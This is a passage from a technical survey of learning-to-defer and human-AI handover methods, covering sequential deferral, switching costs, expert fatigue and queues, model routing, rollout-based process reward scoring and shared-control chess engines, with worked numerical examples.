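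Specialising helps because the classifier is limited; one that could give the best possible answer to every input would gain nothing from it. Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier first and adding deferral later can fail. In their example, a classifier that can only draw a straight line tries to fit two groups of cases and separates the labels in neither. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

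Mozannar and Sontag train both parts together by treating "defer" as one more label. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary labels and "defer". Each training example adds to the loss −log of the probability on the correct label and, if the expert got that example right, also −log of the probability on "defer". Where the expert was wrong, the loss trains the model only to predict the label. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that exactly minimises this loss makes the same decisions as the best rule. They also suggest giving less weight to the labels of examples that the expert gets right, so that a limited classifier focuses more on the examples the expert gets wrong.

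An expert can be worth consulting even if its answers are usually wrong. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but always forecasts too high. The forecast may be well worth the fee to someone who can subtract the bias, but someone who has to use it unchanged may do better without it. The paper's system learns such corrections while it decides whose answers to buy. On four streams of test data, it had lower total costs than seven alternatives that used the answers unchanged.

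### An example with two steps

All of these rules treat each case as separate from the next. An invented example shows how that can go wrong in a longer task. A program and an engineer are restoring a failed server, and the next step is to find the cause. The program finds it 70% of the time and the engineer 60%. Their chances of restoring the server after that step depend on who took it:

| Situation after the next step | Program finishes | Engineer finishes |
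|---|---|---|
| The step was right | 95% | 90% |
| The program's step was wrong | 10% | 40% |
| The engineer's step was wrong | – | 65% |

Once the engineer takes over, he stays in charge. A comparison of accuracy on the next step favours the program by 10 points. The chances of restoring the server are:

- Hand over now: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80.
- Wait one step, then hand over only if the program was wrong: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785.

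Handing over now is better, even though the program is more likely to get the next step right. The engineer recovers well from his own mistakes, perhaps because he remembers what he has ruled out, but badly from the program's. If a good note from the program raised his chance of recovering after its mistakes from 40% to above 45%, waiting would be better.

Waiting succeeds 78.5% of the time only if somebody notices when the program's step is wrong. Otherwise, the best plan after waiting is to call the engineer in every case, which succeeds 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 75% of the time.

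Suppose a handover carries a penalty c, measured in the same units as the chance of success. Handing over now is worth 0.80 − c. Waiting is worth 0.785 − 0.3c, because the engineer is needed only 30% of the time. The two are equal when 0.7c = 0.015, so waiting is better if c exceeds about 0.021.

Handing over now should be compared with waiting, not with never handing over. The program restores the server alone in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 69.5% of cases, so a comparison with never handing over would justify an immediate handover at any cost up to 0.105. At a cost of 0.05, for instance, handing over now is worth 0.75 and never handing over is worth 0.695, but waiting is worth 0.77.

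### Deferring now or one step later

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, turn the comparison between now and one step later into a general rule. They assume a fixed machine policy and a set of records from experts who made every decision themselves. Deferral lasts for one step, after which the system chooses again. The finisher is therefore a mixture of machine and expert, and the deferral rule itself determines the mixture. The method has four steps:

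1. Use the records to estimate how the environment responds to each action at each time, and sample several plausible models of it.
2. Start at the end of the task and work backwards, so that the rule for later steps is already available when the method reaches an earlier one.
3. For each state, calculate two values in every sampled model: one if the machine acts now and the mixture acts afterwards, and one if the expert acts now and the mixture acts afterwards.
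4. Subtract a cost c from the second value. Defer if the result is still higher than the first value in more than a chosen share τ of the models.

In symbols, the system defers in state s at time t if

P(V[machine now, mixture later] < V[expert now, mixture later] − c) > τ.

A low c suits intensive care, where doctors can afford to intervene often, and a higher one suits the treatment of chronic illness.

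This rule differs from the server example in two ways. First, if the engineer could return control after finding the cause, deferring now would succeed 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 83% of the time, because the program is slightly better at finishing from there. Second, the rule as Joshi and colleagues write it subtracts c from the value of deferring now but not from the value of deferring later. With permanent handovers, it would therefore switch to waiting at c = 0.015, although an immediate handover remains better up to c = 0.021.

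They tested the rule in four settings. The first is an artificial task with eight states and 15 time steps. Every state earns 1 point except one, which loses 5, and the machine's choices in three earlier states make the bad one more likely. A good rule has to defer in those earlier states, before anything has gone wrong. The second setting is a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which a virtual patient's characteristics gradually change over 24 hours. The other two use records of 32,960 people with HIV. In one of these, the "machine" follows a first-line drug therapy and the "expert" follows the second-line therapy that medical guidelines recommend when the virus may have become resistant. In the other, both follow first-line therapies, which suit different subtypes of the virus.

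The table compares total rewards before any deferral costs. For single-decision rules, it gives the better of the results from Madras and colleagues' method and Mozannar and Sontag's method.

| Setting | Machine alone | Expert alone | Single-decision rule | Sequential rule | Steps deferred by the sequential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | −1.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 40% |
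| HIV, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 46% |

The sequential rule had the highest average in every setting, though its lead over the expert in the first HIV case was within the margin of error. Deferring at the wrong moments can be worse than never deferring. In the first HIV case, both single-decision rules did worse than the machine alone.

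Joshi and colleagues also tried a version of their rule that used only the immediate reward. It scored 36.8 on the diabetes simulator, almost as much as the full rule, but only 5.6 on the artificial task and 9.7 and 4.6 in the two HIV cases. The effects of insulin appear quickly in the simulator, so looking ahead seems to matter most when mistakes take a long time to show.

### Separate prices for control and for switching

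A single cost per deferral cannot distinguish the expense of having an expert in charge from the effort of changing over. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, charge for the two separately. Their model has two layers. A switching policy first chooses who acts, and that agent's own policy then chooses the action. If agent d had control last, the lowest expected cost from state s at time t is

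v_t(s, d) = min over d′ of {c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d) + E[c′(s, a) + v_{t+1}(s′, d′)]}.

Here c_c(d′) is the cost of giving control to agent d′ for this step, c_x(d′, d) is the cost of switching from d to d′, and c′(s, a) is the cost of the action a that d′ then takes. The last term carries forward both the new state and which agent is now in control. Every switch has a cost whenever it happens, so this model includes the cost of a later handover as well as an immediate one, as the 0.021 threshold in the server example does.

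The separate layers also help with learning. One set of estimates describes how each driver behaves, and another describes how the road responds. When a new driver arrives, the system can keep its estimates of the road.

They tested this with simulated cars on a three-lane road. The penalty was 2 points for driving over grass, 4 for hitting a stone and 10 for hitting another car. The machine had trained on roads without traffic. The simulated human estimated the penalty for each lane, with some random error, and chose the lane with the lowest estimate. This worked better than the machine's policy in heavy traffic. The algorithm learned to give the machine control on quiet roads and the human control on busy ones, and it switched more often when there was no penalty for switching or for human control. With one human-machine pair, it did about as well as a standard learning algorithm. With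 ten different humans, sharing learned information about the road across them gave it a clear advantage.

The agents can have different actions available. In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti train a manager that learns a value Q(s, d) for giving the next move in state s to agent d. This is a continuation value in which the step is the choice of who acts. In their maze, some agents move one square per turn and others move two or three, so a fast agent can hit a wall where a slow one would turn. The manager observes only the state, which agent it chose and what happened next.

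### Partners the system has never met

Both of those methods learn while the partners work together, which is not always possible. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study a program, the novice, that has mastered its training tasks alone. It then faces unfamiliar tasks with help from an expert it has never worked with. At every step, a coordination policy chooses which of them acts. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), has 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert takes, averaged over a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, leaving every step to the expert scores roughly zero.

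Designers have to choose a coordination policy before the expert is available. Danesh and colleagues therefore test candidate policies on the training tasks, using the novice in place of the expert and an undertrained copy in place of the novice. Policies selected this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

But no method came first in more than three. One of the strongest methods handed over at random, with a probability tuned during the rehearsal. Most of the others handed over when the novice's confidence fell below a threshold or when the situation looked unfamiliar.

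To find out what held these methods back, the researchers replaced one part at a time. Choosing among the same candidate policies with full knowledge of how each would perform made little difference in most environments. Adding candidates trained with the real expert on the real test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19. They conclude that simple thresholds cannot express good enough rules. A confidence threshold also reflects how unsure the novice is about its next action, whereas the decision should depend on how much better the task would end if the expert acted instead. Handing over doesn't help an unsure novice if the expert would do no better. A novice may also be confident when its next action would leave the expert in a position it cannot recover from.

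### Experts who tire and experts with a queue

The methods so far assume that the expert's accuracy is constant, but people get tired. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. To account for such changes, they replace the expert's overall chance of being right about a case with the chance at that moment. One version of their method learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a working session. The other uses a neural network with a memory, which also receives the outcome of the expert's most recent checked answer.

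They tested both on image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The two versions raised the share of correct labels by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the version with a memory gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. Removing all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the share of correct labels by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

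With this approach, the system learns whether the expert was right only when it defers a case, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect when the expert recovers. In these experiments, the expert's accuracy depends only on time, so sending the expert fewer cases does nothing to prevent fatigue. If fatigue comes from the work itself, each deferral makes the expert slightly worse at the next one, and the deferral rule should account for that.

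A queue makes the cost of deferral depend on earlier deferrals. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers questions and can send them to human experts, who work through them in turn. With b questions in the queue at time t, the system should defer if

c_e(1 − h_j) > M_t(b).

The left side is the expected cost of the model's answer being wrong, where c_e is the cost of an error and h_j is the model's accuracy at confidence level j. M_t(b) is the fee for the expert's review plus the expected increase in later costs from a longer queue.

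In the main experiments of Saketos and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If experts answered immediately, the system should defer to them whenever the model's accuracy was below 75%. But the experts finish a question in only 35% of rounds. By the researchers' formula, the accuracy threshold is then at most about 69%, and it falls as the queue grows. An answer that is worth checking when the queue is short may therefore not be worth checking when it is long.

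The system does not know the model's accuracy at first and, as before, it finds out whether the model was right only on the questions it defers. Saketos and colleagues start from pessimistic estimates, so the system defers more until it has evidence that the model can be trusted. This mattered most on medical exam questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A rule that treated the confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best learning rule. They assume that the experts are always right, so their analysis leaves out the drift that Mou and colleagues study.

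### People who step in unasked

In the work above, the system decides when to hand control to the person. Drivers and pilots can also take over without being asked, but they may fail to do so. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes the probability p that a person who should step in unasked does so.

Suppose the team would save an amount G by having the person in control. Taking over costs the person h in effort, and a request from the machine costs a further a but makes the transfer certain. An unrequested takeover is then worth pG − h, and a requested one is worth G − h − a. Relying on the person to step in makes sense if G is at least h/p, since otherwise the attempt is not worth the effort, and at most a/(1 − p), since otherwise a request is better. Both conditions can hold only if

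p ≥ h/(h + a).

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the machine should rely on the person to take over unasked only if the person is at least 60% likely to do so. *Flip-Team* (2026) derives similar threshold rules for a wider class of systems.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested their rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with one mathematical controller standing in for the human and another for the machine. The probability of stepping in was 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the descent and 0.4 near the end. Their rule had an average total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human flew throughout and 45.6 when the machine did. A simpler rule, which called the human whenever the drone was far from its target, had a cost of 55.3, worse than never switching, even though the human flew 41% of the time. Banik and Hovakimyan's rule was given the probabilities of stepping in beforehand, but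 in practice a system would have to estimate them from past takeovers.

### Reading a partial run before choosing the finisher

The finisher can also be a second, more expensive AI model. Routers, which choose between a cheap and an expensive model, usually rely on the task description alone. But a bug report may not show whether the fix takes one line or changes to several files. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets the cheap model work for three turns first. Another model then reads this partial trajectory and estimates how likely the cheap model is to succeed. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. Otherwise, the expensive model starts the task over from the original description.

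The expensive model starts from scratch, so the first three turns only help decide which model finishes the task. Son and colleagues restart for two reasons. Learning when to continue from partial work would require many runs of the expensive model, and seeing the cheap model's reasoning can lead the expensive one into the same mistakes. The second reason fits an earlier finding by Ganz and colleagues that a stronger GPT model did better without the weaker one's record.

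Son and colleagues prove that a perfect decision-maker never does worse by reading the partial run in addition to the task description. The theorem does not show that the run is worth doing, because it compares decisions and leaves out the resources used by the three turns. It also does not cover a decision-maker that makes mistakes.

The researchers tested routers on real software faults, with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 as the cheap models and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one. They measured how much of the expensive model's advantage each router kept at different levels of spending, on a scale where 1 means matching the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek, their router scored 0.78, which was 0.15 higher than the same router without the partial run. With GPT-5 mini, it scored 0.12 higher than the best alternative. At some settings, the pair repaired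 more faults than Gemini alone, because each model could solve some tasks that the other could not.

The router has a similar limitation to the confidence thresholds in YRC-Bench. It estimates the cheap model's chance of success but treats the expensive model's chance as the same for every task. It will therefore trigger a restart, with its added cost, even on a task that neither model can do. This may help explain why the routers that best predicted the cheap model's success were not always the ones that saved the most.

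### What simulated experts leave untested

In almost all of these experiments, a program or a formula replaces the person. The clinician in the diabetes simulator is a learned policy with some random actions, and the experts in YRC-Bench are trained or hand-written programs. The replayed annotators are real people, but they labelled their images before the system existed, so the test cannot show how they would respond if they received only the cases the system found difficult.

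Simulated experts can also take control at once and at full skill. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume that switching does not change how anyone acts, but they acknowledge that people often violate this assumption. A driver who has been reading, for example, needs time to regain control. Danesh and colleagues point out that their experts lack human variability and biases, and that their fee per step is fixed. Unlike a program, a person might be distracted by random handovers or learn to ignore requests. The good results for random handovers may therefore not carry over to people.

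The models also assume that an expert does equally well from a given state no matter who produced that state. In the sequential rule and the two-layer model, the expert's policy depends only on the state. If a simulation of the failed server recorded only "wrong cause identified", the engineer would have the same simulated chance of success after the program's mistake as after his own. With a 65% chance in both cases, the simulated value of waiting would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86, higher than the 0.80 for an immediate handover. In the example, waiting is worth only 0.785, which is less than an immediate handover.

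A modeller can fix this by including in the state who took the earlier steps and what the expert knows about them. But the model then needs data on how well people recover from a machine's mistakes, which records of experts who worked alone from the start don't contain.

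## Scoring reasoning steps by letting a model finish them

Researchers studying how well a language model recovers from someone else's mistakes can generate their own data, with as many rollouts as their compute budget allows. Much of this work uses mathematics problems because a program can check the final answer.

### From rollouts to scores

To score a step, researchers cut a written solution just after it and give the problem and the steps so far to a reference finisher, a model used only for scoring. They sample K rollouts and count how many reach the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the count into a score:

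- The soft estimate is the share of rollouts that succeed: (1/K) Σ 1{rollout k is right}.
- The hard estimate is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if none does.

The soft estimate approximates the continuation value for the reference finisher. The hard estimate also depends on the number of rollouts, K. If each rollout succeeds with probability q, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. At q = 0.1, that is 57% with eight rollouts and 97% with 32. Adding rollouts therefore makes the soft estimate more precise, but it also raises the chance that a weak step gets a hard label of 1.

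Rollouts require a lot of computation. *SCAN* points out that running eight for each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 completions. Eight is also a small sample. If the true chance of success is one half, the soft estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to training a scorer to reproduce this estimate as if it were exact. Their scorer predicts a range of plausible success rates and is trained to make the observed count likely, so it also indicates how reliable each score is. When they used both the score and its reliability to choose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary scorer, depending on the underlying model.

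Scoring a move by letting a fixed player finish is older than language models. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) traces it to programs that compared candidate moves by continuing each one with the same base policy. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) used the idea to train a learner from an expert. In its algorithm, AggreVaTe, the expert performs a task until a random moment, when the algorithm tries an action. The expert then finishes the task, and the algorithm records the cost from that point on. The learner trains to choose actions that lead to low costs, and further rounds collect examples from situations the learner itself gets into. These costs are a good guide for a learner that will afterwards act about as well as the expert.

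In *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when the reference policy is flawed. If the reference finishes every rollout, the learner may never learn that departing from the reference's choices would do far better, but it gets no benefit from the reference if it finishes every rollout itself. The paper therefore recommends finishing with a mixture of the two.

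*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied rollouts to language models' reasoning to train a process reward model without human labels. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K (school word problems) and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH (competition problems). Also using the reward model to choose among several answers raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%.

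### How the finisher distorts the score

A hypothetical example shows how much a step's score depends on the finisher. A model working on a hard problem has a 2% chance of solving it from its current point. Its next line could be a correct step that raises the chance to 4%, a wrong step that lowers it to 0.5%, or a restatement of the problem that leaves it unchanged. We get two stronger finishers by letting the same model make 32 or 1,000 attempts and having a perfect checker pick out a correct answer if there is one. The best of K attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K, where q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

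| Situation | One attempt | Best of 32 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the next line | 2% | 48% | 100% |
| After the correct step | 4% | 73% | 100% |
| After the wrong step | 0.5% | 15% | 99.3% |
| After the restatement | 2% | 48% | 100% |

With the weakest finisher, all eight rollouts from the correct step fail 72% of the time, and the step then gets a hard label of 0. The strongest finisher nearly always recovers from the wrong step, so that step scores well. The middle finisher separates the two steps clearly, at least with soft estimates.

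*SCAN* calls these errors under-estimation and over-estimation and measures them on ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. Four models served as finishers, with eight rollouts per step. The first step from which no rollout succeeded counted as the predicted mistake. Predicting the mistake too early counted as under-estimation, and predicting it too late or not at all counted as over-estimation. The predicted position was wrong for 56.2% of solutions with Llama-3.1-8B as the finisher and for 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

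The researchers also had the finishers attempt every problem 16 times from scratch to see where each type of error arose. Under-estimation was concentrated in problems the finisher rarely solved. Over-estimation by the more capable Qwen model was concentrated in problems it usually solved, while Llama's was spread more evenly. Labels were most accurate overall on problems the finisher usually solved, which suggests that weak finishers caused more labeling errors here than strong ones. *SCAN* concludes that the finisher's ability should match the difficulty of the problem.

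Its remedy is to keep mainly problems that the finisher usually solves, and to divide the soft estimates near the predicted mistake by the finisher's success rate when starting from scratch. This reduced the share of wrong labels to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. The division fully corrects for skill only if a weaker finisher's success rate is the same fraction of a stronger one's after every step, in which case both finishers would rank the steps identically even without the correction.

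A larger finisher doesn't necessarily give more accurate labels. Xie and colleagues compared hard estimates from seven finishers with human labels for individual steps. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the human labels more often than those from a general model with 32 billion. Xie and colleagues then had another model read each successful rollout, and counted the rollout as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step in question. Agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%. This check addresses only over-estimation, because either the step or the finisher could be at fault when a rollout fails.

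### Rewarding progress under a second finisher

Setlur and colleagues start from a different goal. They want scores that help a particular model, the solver, to reach more right answers, whether or not the scores match human judgements of correctness. Their score for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a).

Here π is the solver, μ is a reference finisher called the prover, and α is a weight. The first term is the solver's chance of success after the step, and the second is the step's advantage for the prover. A model trained to predict the second term is called a process advantage verifier.

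Setlur and colleagues use the prover's advantage, A^μ, because its continuation value, Q^μ, would reward steps that achieve nothing. In the table, the restatement makes no progress but scores 48% with the best of 32. When they trained a solver with Q^μ instead, it learned to open its answers by rephrasing the problem and failed to move on to better solutions. In an exact calculation, Q^μ and A^μ would have the same effect on training, because they differ by V^μ(s), which is the same for every step available in a state. But actual training samples only a few steps, and a positive score makes the solver more likely to repeat whichever one it happened to write.

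The same reasoning shows why adding the solver's own advantages to training on final outcomes makes the average update larger without changing its direction. Each update makes a sampled step more likely in proportion to its score. Adding an amount to the score that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of the available steps must still sum to 1. Since A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the average update with the score Q^π + αA^π is 1 + α times the update with Q^π alone.

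A very weak or very strong prover doesn't help much either, because its advantages are close to zero for almost every step. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a small network that had to write ten symbols containing a hidden sequence of five, and was rewarded only for the complete sequence. They varied the prover's skill on a scale where the untrained solver stood at about 5. With a prover at 10, the solver reached 100% accuracy in 350 updates, whereas the final reward alone was ineffective. Only provers between about 8 and 15 helped, all of them better than the untrained solver.

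#### What makes a prover complementary

Setlur and colleagues call a prover complementary if its advantages vary widely among the steps that the solver writes and its ranking of those steps does not conflict too strongly with the solver's. They prove that one small update improves the solver by at least an amount proportional to the variance of the prover's advantages, A^μ, plus the average product of A^μ and the solver's own advantages, A^π.

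The published proof drops a minus sign, however, and the variance of A^μ cannot guarantee an improvement by itself. Suppose the solver would do equally well after every available step. By the performance difference lemma, changing how often it takes each step then changes nothing, however sharply the prover separates them. For a small update with α = 1, the lemma gives an improvement roughly proportional to

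Var(A^π) + E[A^π A^μ],

taken over the steps that the solver writes. Training on outcomes alone would provide the first term. The second is the prover's contribution, and it equals the correlation between the two sets of advantages times the standard deviation of each. Both of the original conditions still matter, but they multiply each other. A prover that separates steps sharply speeds up learning if it agrees with the solver, and slows or reverses it if it disagrees.

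This explains how a weaker finisher can improve a stronger solver. Suppose the solver writes two steps equally often and succeeds 92% of the time after one and 88% after the other, because it can recover from most bad steps. A weaker prover succeeds 60% and 20% of the time after the same steps. The solver's advantages are ±0.02 and the prover's are ±0.20, so the first term is 0.0004 and the second is 0.004. Their sum is eleven times the first term alone, so early learning is eleven times as fast with the prover, although the solver's success rate can rise only from 90% to 92%. If the prover ranked the steps the other way round, the solver would get worse.

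A safe choice of prover is the best of K attempts by the solver. Its success rate rises whenever the solver's does, so the two always rank the steps available in a state in the same order. When the solver rarely succeeds, this prover also widens the gaps between steps. In the table, the gap between the correct and the wrong step grows from 3.5 points with one attempt to 58 points with the best of 32.

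### Results from 2024 and a later comparison

Setlur and colleagues tested these ideas on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are now far behind the best models. For each solver, they estimated the value of more than 300,000 partial solutions to MATH problems by running 20 rollouts from each one.

They first used the scores in beam search, which keeps a limited number of partial solutions, samples several next steps for each and continues with the best-scoring results. The prover was the best of four attempts by the solver. This search was 8 to 10% more accurate than generating complete solutions and choosing one with a scorer trained on final answers. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient according to the paper's summary, or 5 to 10 times according to its results section.

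With the smallest solver, taking the best of four attempts made a better prover than taking the best of two or 32. When the three models served as provers for one another, the 2B solver did best with the 9B prover, and the 9B solver did best with the 27B prover. The 27B solver did better with the 9B prover than with itself as prover. The 9B model is both weaker than the 27B solver and a different model, so this comparison can't show which difference helped. A fairer test of whether weakness helps would include a different model as strong as the solver.

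In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's advantages improved accuracy by more than 7% over training on final answers alone, and the 2B solver reached a given accuracy about six times as fast. Earlier attempts to use automatic step scores this way had gained only 1 to 2%. The 2B model was the best prover for both the 2B and the 9B solver. For the 2B solver, this prover was a frozen earlier copy of the solver, which the solver soon surpassed. This is consistent with the argument that a solver's own advantages are useless, because that argument applies only to the solver's current version.

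Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) later found a smaller benefit in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They labelled the same 80,000 solutions in several ways and trained a scorer on each set of labels. Adding a prover's advantages to plain rollout scores raised the result on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, from 38.8 to 49.6. But when the scorer chose among complete solutions to MATH problems, accuracy rose only from 45.4% to 47.2%, and producing the labels required generating 2.4 times as much text.

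Lee and colleagues also tried a method without rollouts, which measures how much a step shifts the model's own probabilities from wrong answers towards the right one. It scored 58.8 on PRMBench and generated about 2% as much text as plain rollouts. Their version of the prover method used a single small prover with four rollouts per step, and they did not use the scores to guide a search over partial solutions. A better-chosen prover might have helped more, but adding a second finisher does not seem to guarantee the large gains of 2024.

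### Correctness against usefulness

Xie and colleagues reject the premise behind all of these scores. They hold that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and should not change with the model that finishes the solution. If a student writes that 7 × 8 = 54, the line is wrong even if a good tutor would still get the right answer from there. Someone looking for the faulty line in a proof needs a verdict that will still hold when a better model comes out. A right final answer also does not show that the reasoning was sound. *SCAN* concedes that rollout labels miss errors in solutions they mark as entirely correct.

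*The Weakest Link Tells It All* argues that a rollout score reflects what happens after a step instead of the step itself. It instead starts from the rule that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. A scorer estimates the probability that the solution up to each step contains an error, and these estimates are combined in a weighted average that gives the most weight to the highest ones. Training fits this average to whether the final answer was right. This method needs no reference model to finish solutions, but its labels still come from final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer despite an error is labeled error-free.

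The best evidence for judging steps by their correctness is that doing so can also help with choosing answers. Xie and colleagues trained two scorers on the same 128,000 solutions, one with ordinary rollout labels and the other with labels they had corrected towards logical correctness. The corrections raised the score for locating mistakes on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 57.4 out of 100. They also raised accuracy in choosing among eight complete solutions from 71.5% to 75.9%, which is about the same as a simple majority vote.

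Choosing among complete solutions, however, is a poor test of how useful a step is to a finisher, because nothing is left to finish and flaws that someone could have repaired earlier will remain. Correctness and usefulness to a finisher can conflict only while work remains, as in beam search or training. In those settings, correctness alone is not enough to choose between two correct steps, such as a restatement and the key idea of a proof.

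Setlur and colleagues reply that step scores are meant to increase the number of correct final answers, so they should measure progress towards them. Li, Huang and colleagues likewise define the value of a partial solution as its probability of ending in a correct answer. On this definition, two finishers can give a step different scores and both be right, because each score measures the probability of success with that finisher. A score is therefore incomplete without the finisher's name. The "noise" that *SCAN* measured is noise only if the score is meant to show whether a step is correct.

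Scorers that are equally good at choosing answers can differ widely in how well they locate mistakes. *SCAN* compared its own scorer, trained only on corrected rollout labels, with one from the developers of Qwen, trained partly on a stronger model's judgements of each step. Both averaged 70.1% when choosing among eight answers, but at locating mistakes, *SCAN*'s scored 59.1 and Qwen's scored 73.5.

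Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, require a good step to be both correct and beneficial. They divide the finisher's success rate after a step by its rate before, and accept the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. A stricter rule requiring every step to raise the success rate worked less well. They also ask a second model to judge each step's correctness and discard any solution where the two methods disagree about a step, which removed about 51% of their data. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the filter also removes steps that are correct but not useful, or useful but not correct. A step that only restates earlier work passes both tests, so the method does not penalise steps that merely waste time.

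### Representing a step's value without acting on it

A model may also fail to finish a task from a good position because it does not use information it represents internally. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the models moved through a five-by-five grid with obstacles, where only neighbouring and previously discovered squares were visible. In the other, they shopped on WebShop, a simulated shopping website, and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how well their purchase matched a request.

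For WebShop, Luo and colleagues estimated the continuation value of clicking on each product by letting the same model finish the task 40 times. In the grid, they used the shortest remaining route on the map known so far, treating undiscovered squares as open. This estimate is closer to the value for a perfect finisher with optimistic beliefs about the map than to the value for the model itself. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to predict which action is better.

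The probe identified the better action while the model chose a worse one at 34 to 58% of the decision points in the grid and 40 to 44% in WebShop. The model was right and the probe wrong in less than 2% of cases in the grid and 8 to 13% in WebShop. In WebShop, the models chose the better of two products only about half the time, which is close to chance, while the probe was right in more than 80% of comparisons.

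A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains the information, but not that the model computes a value. In WebShop, word overlap between the request and the product is already a strong predictor. The grid provides better evidence because the probe still ranked moves correctly when the agent had to take a detour and straight-line distance would have been misleading.

Luo and colleagues also tried to make the models act on this information. Shifting a model's internal activity along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Shifts worked better when they were modelled on how the activity naturally changes when the options differ in value, especially in the later layers of the network. This steering raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452. All three models improved on both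 tasks. In the grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the best-scoring valid move, so some of the improvement there may not come from steering.

The performance difference lemma gives a reason to expect the improvement in WebShop, where the steering favoured clicks that the probe rated as better for the unsteered model. But the steered model is the one that finishes the task. The 40 continuations measured how well the unsteered model would do after each click, so they may understate the value of a product page to a model that makes better use of the information it has.

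## Chess engines that share a game with a weaker partner

In a rollout, the reference finisher takes over once and works alone to the end. Two players who share one side of a chess game depend on each other more closely, because the weaker one may have to move at any moment and the stronger one must then continue from the resulting position. Hamade and colleagues used this setting in 2024 to test whether a strong engine makes a better partner if it plans for a weak teammate. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), West, Anderson and colleagues credit them with showing that learning to win as a team differs from learning to win alone.

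The strong engine was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela learned entirely by playing against itself, and *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) mentions its reputation for an "alien" style. The weak partner was Maia, which learned from human games to predict the move a person of a given rating would make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia and found that the usual ways of weakening ordinary engines do not reproduce human play at a particular level.

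### A coin toss and a named piece

In one of the two games, a coin toss before each move decides whether the team's strong or weak engine plays it. The engines cannot communicate and have no access to the results of later tosses. After any move, a random mix of the two engines therefore finishes the game.

Suppose the strong engine can choose between an attack and a quiet move. If it also makes the team's next move, the attack wins 80% of the time and the quiet move 65%. But the attack needs a difficult follow-up, which the weak partner finds only 30% of the time, and missing it cuts the chance of winning to 20%. After the quiet move, the team still wins 60% of the time if the partner plays next. With a fair coin, the values are:

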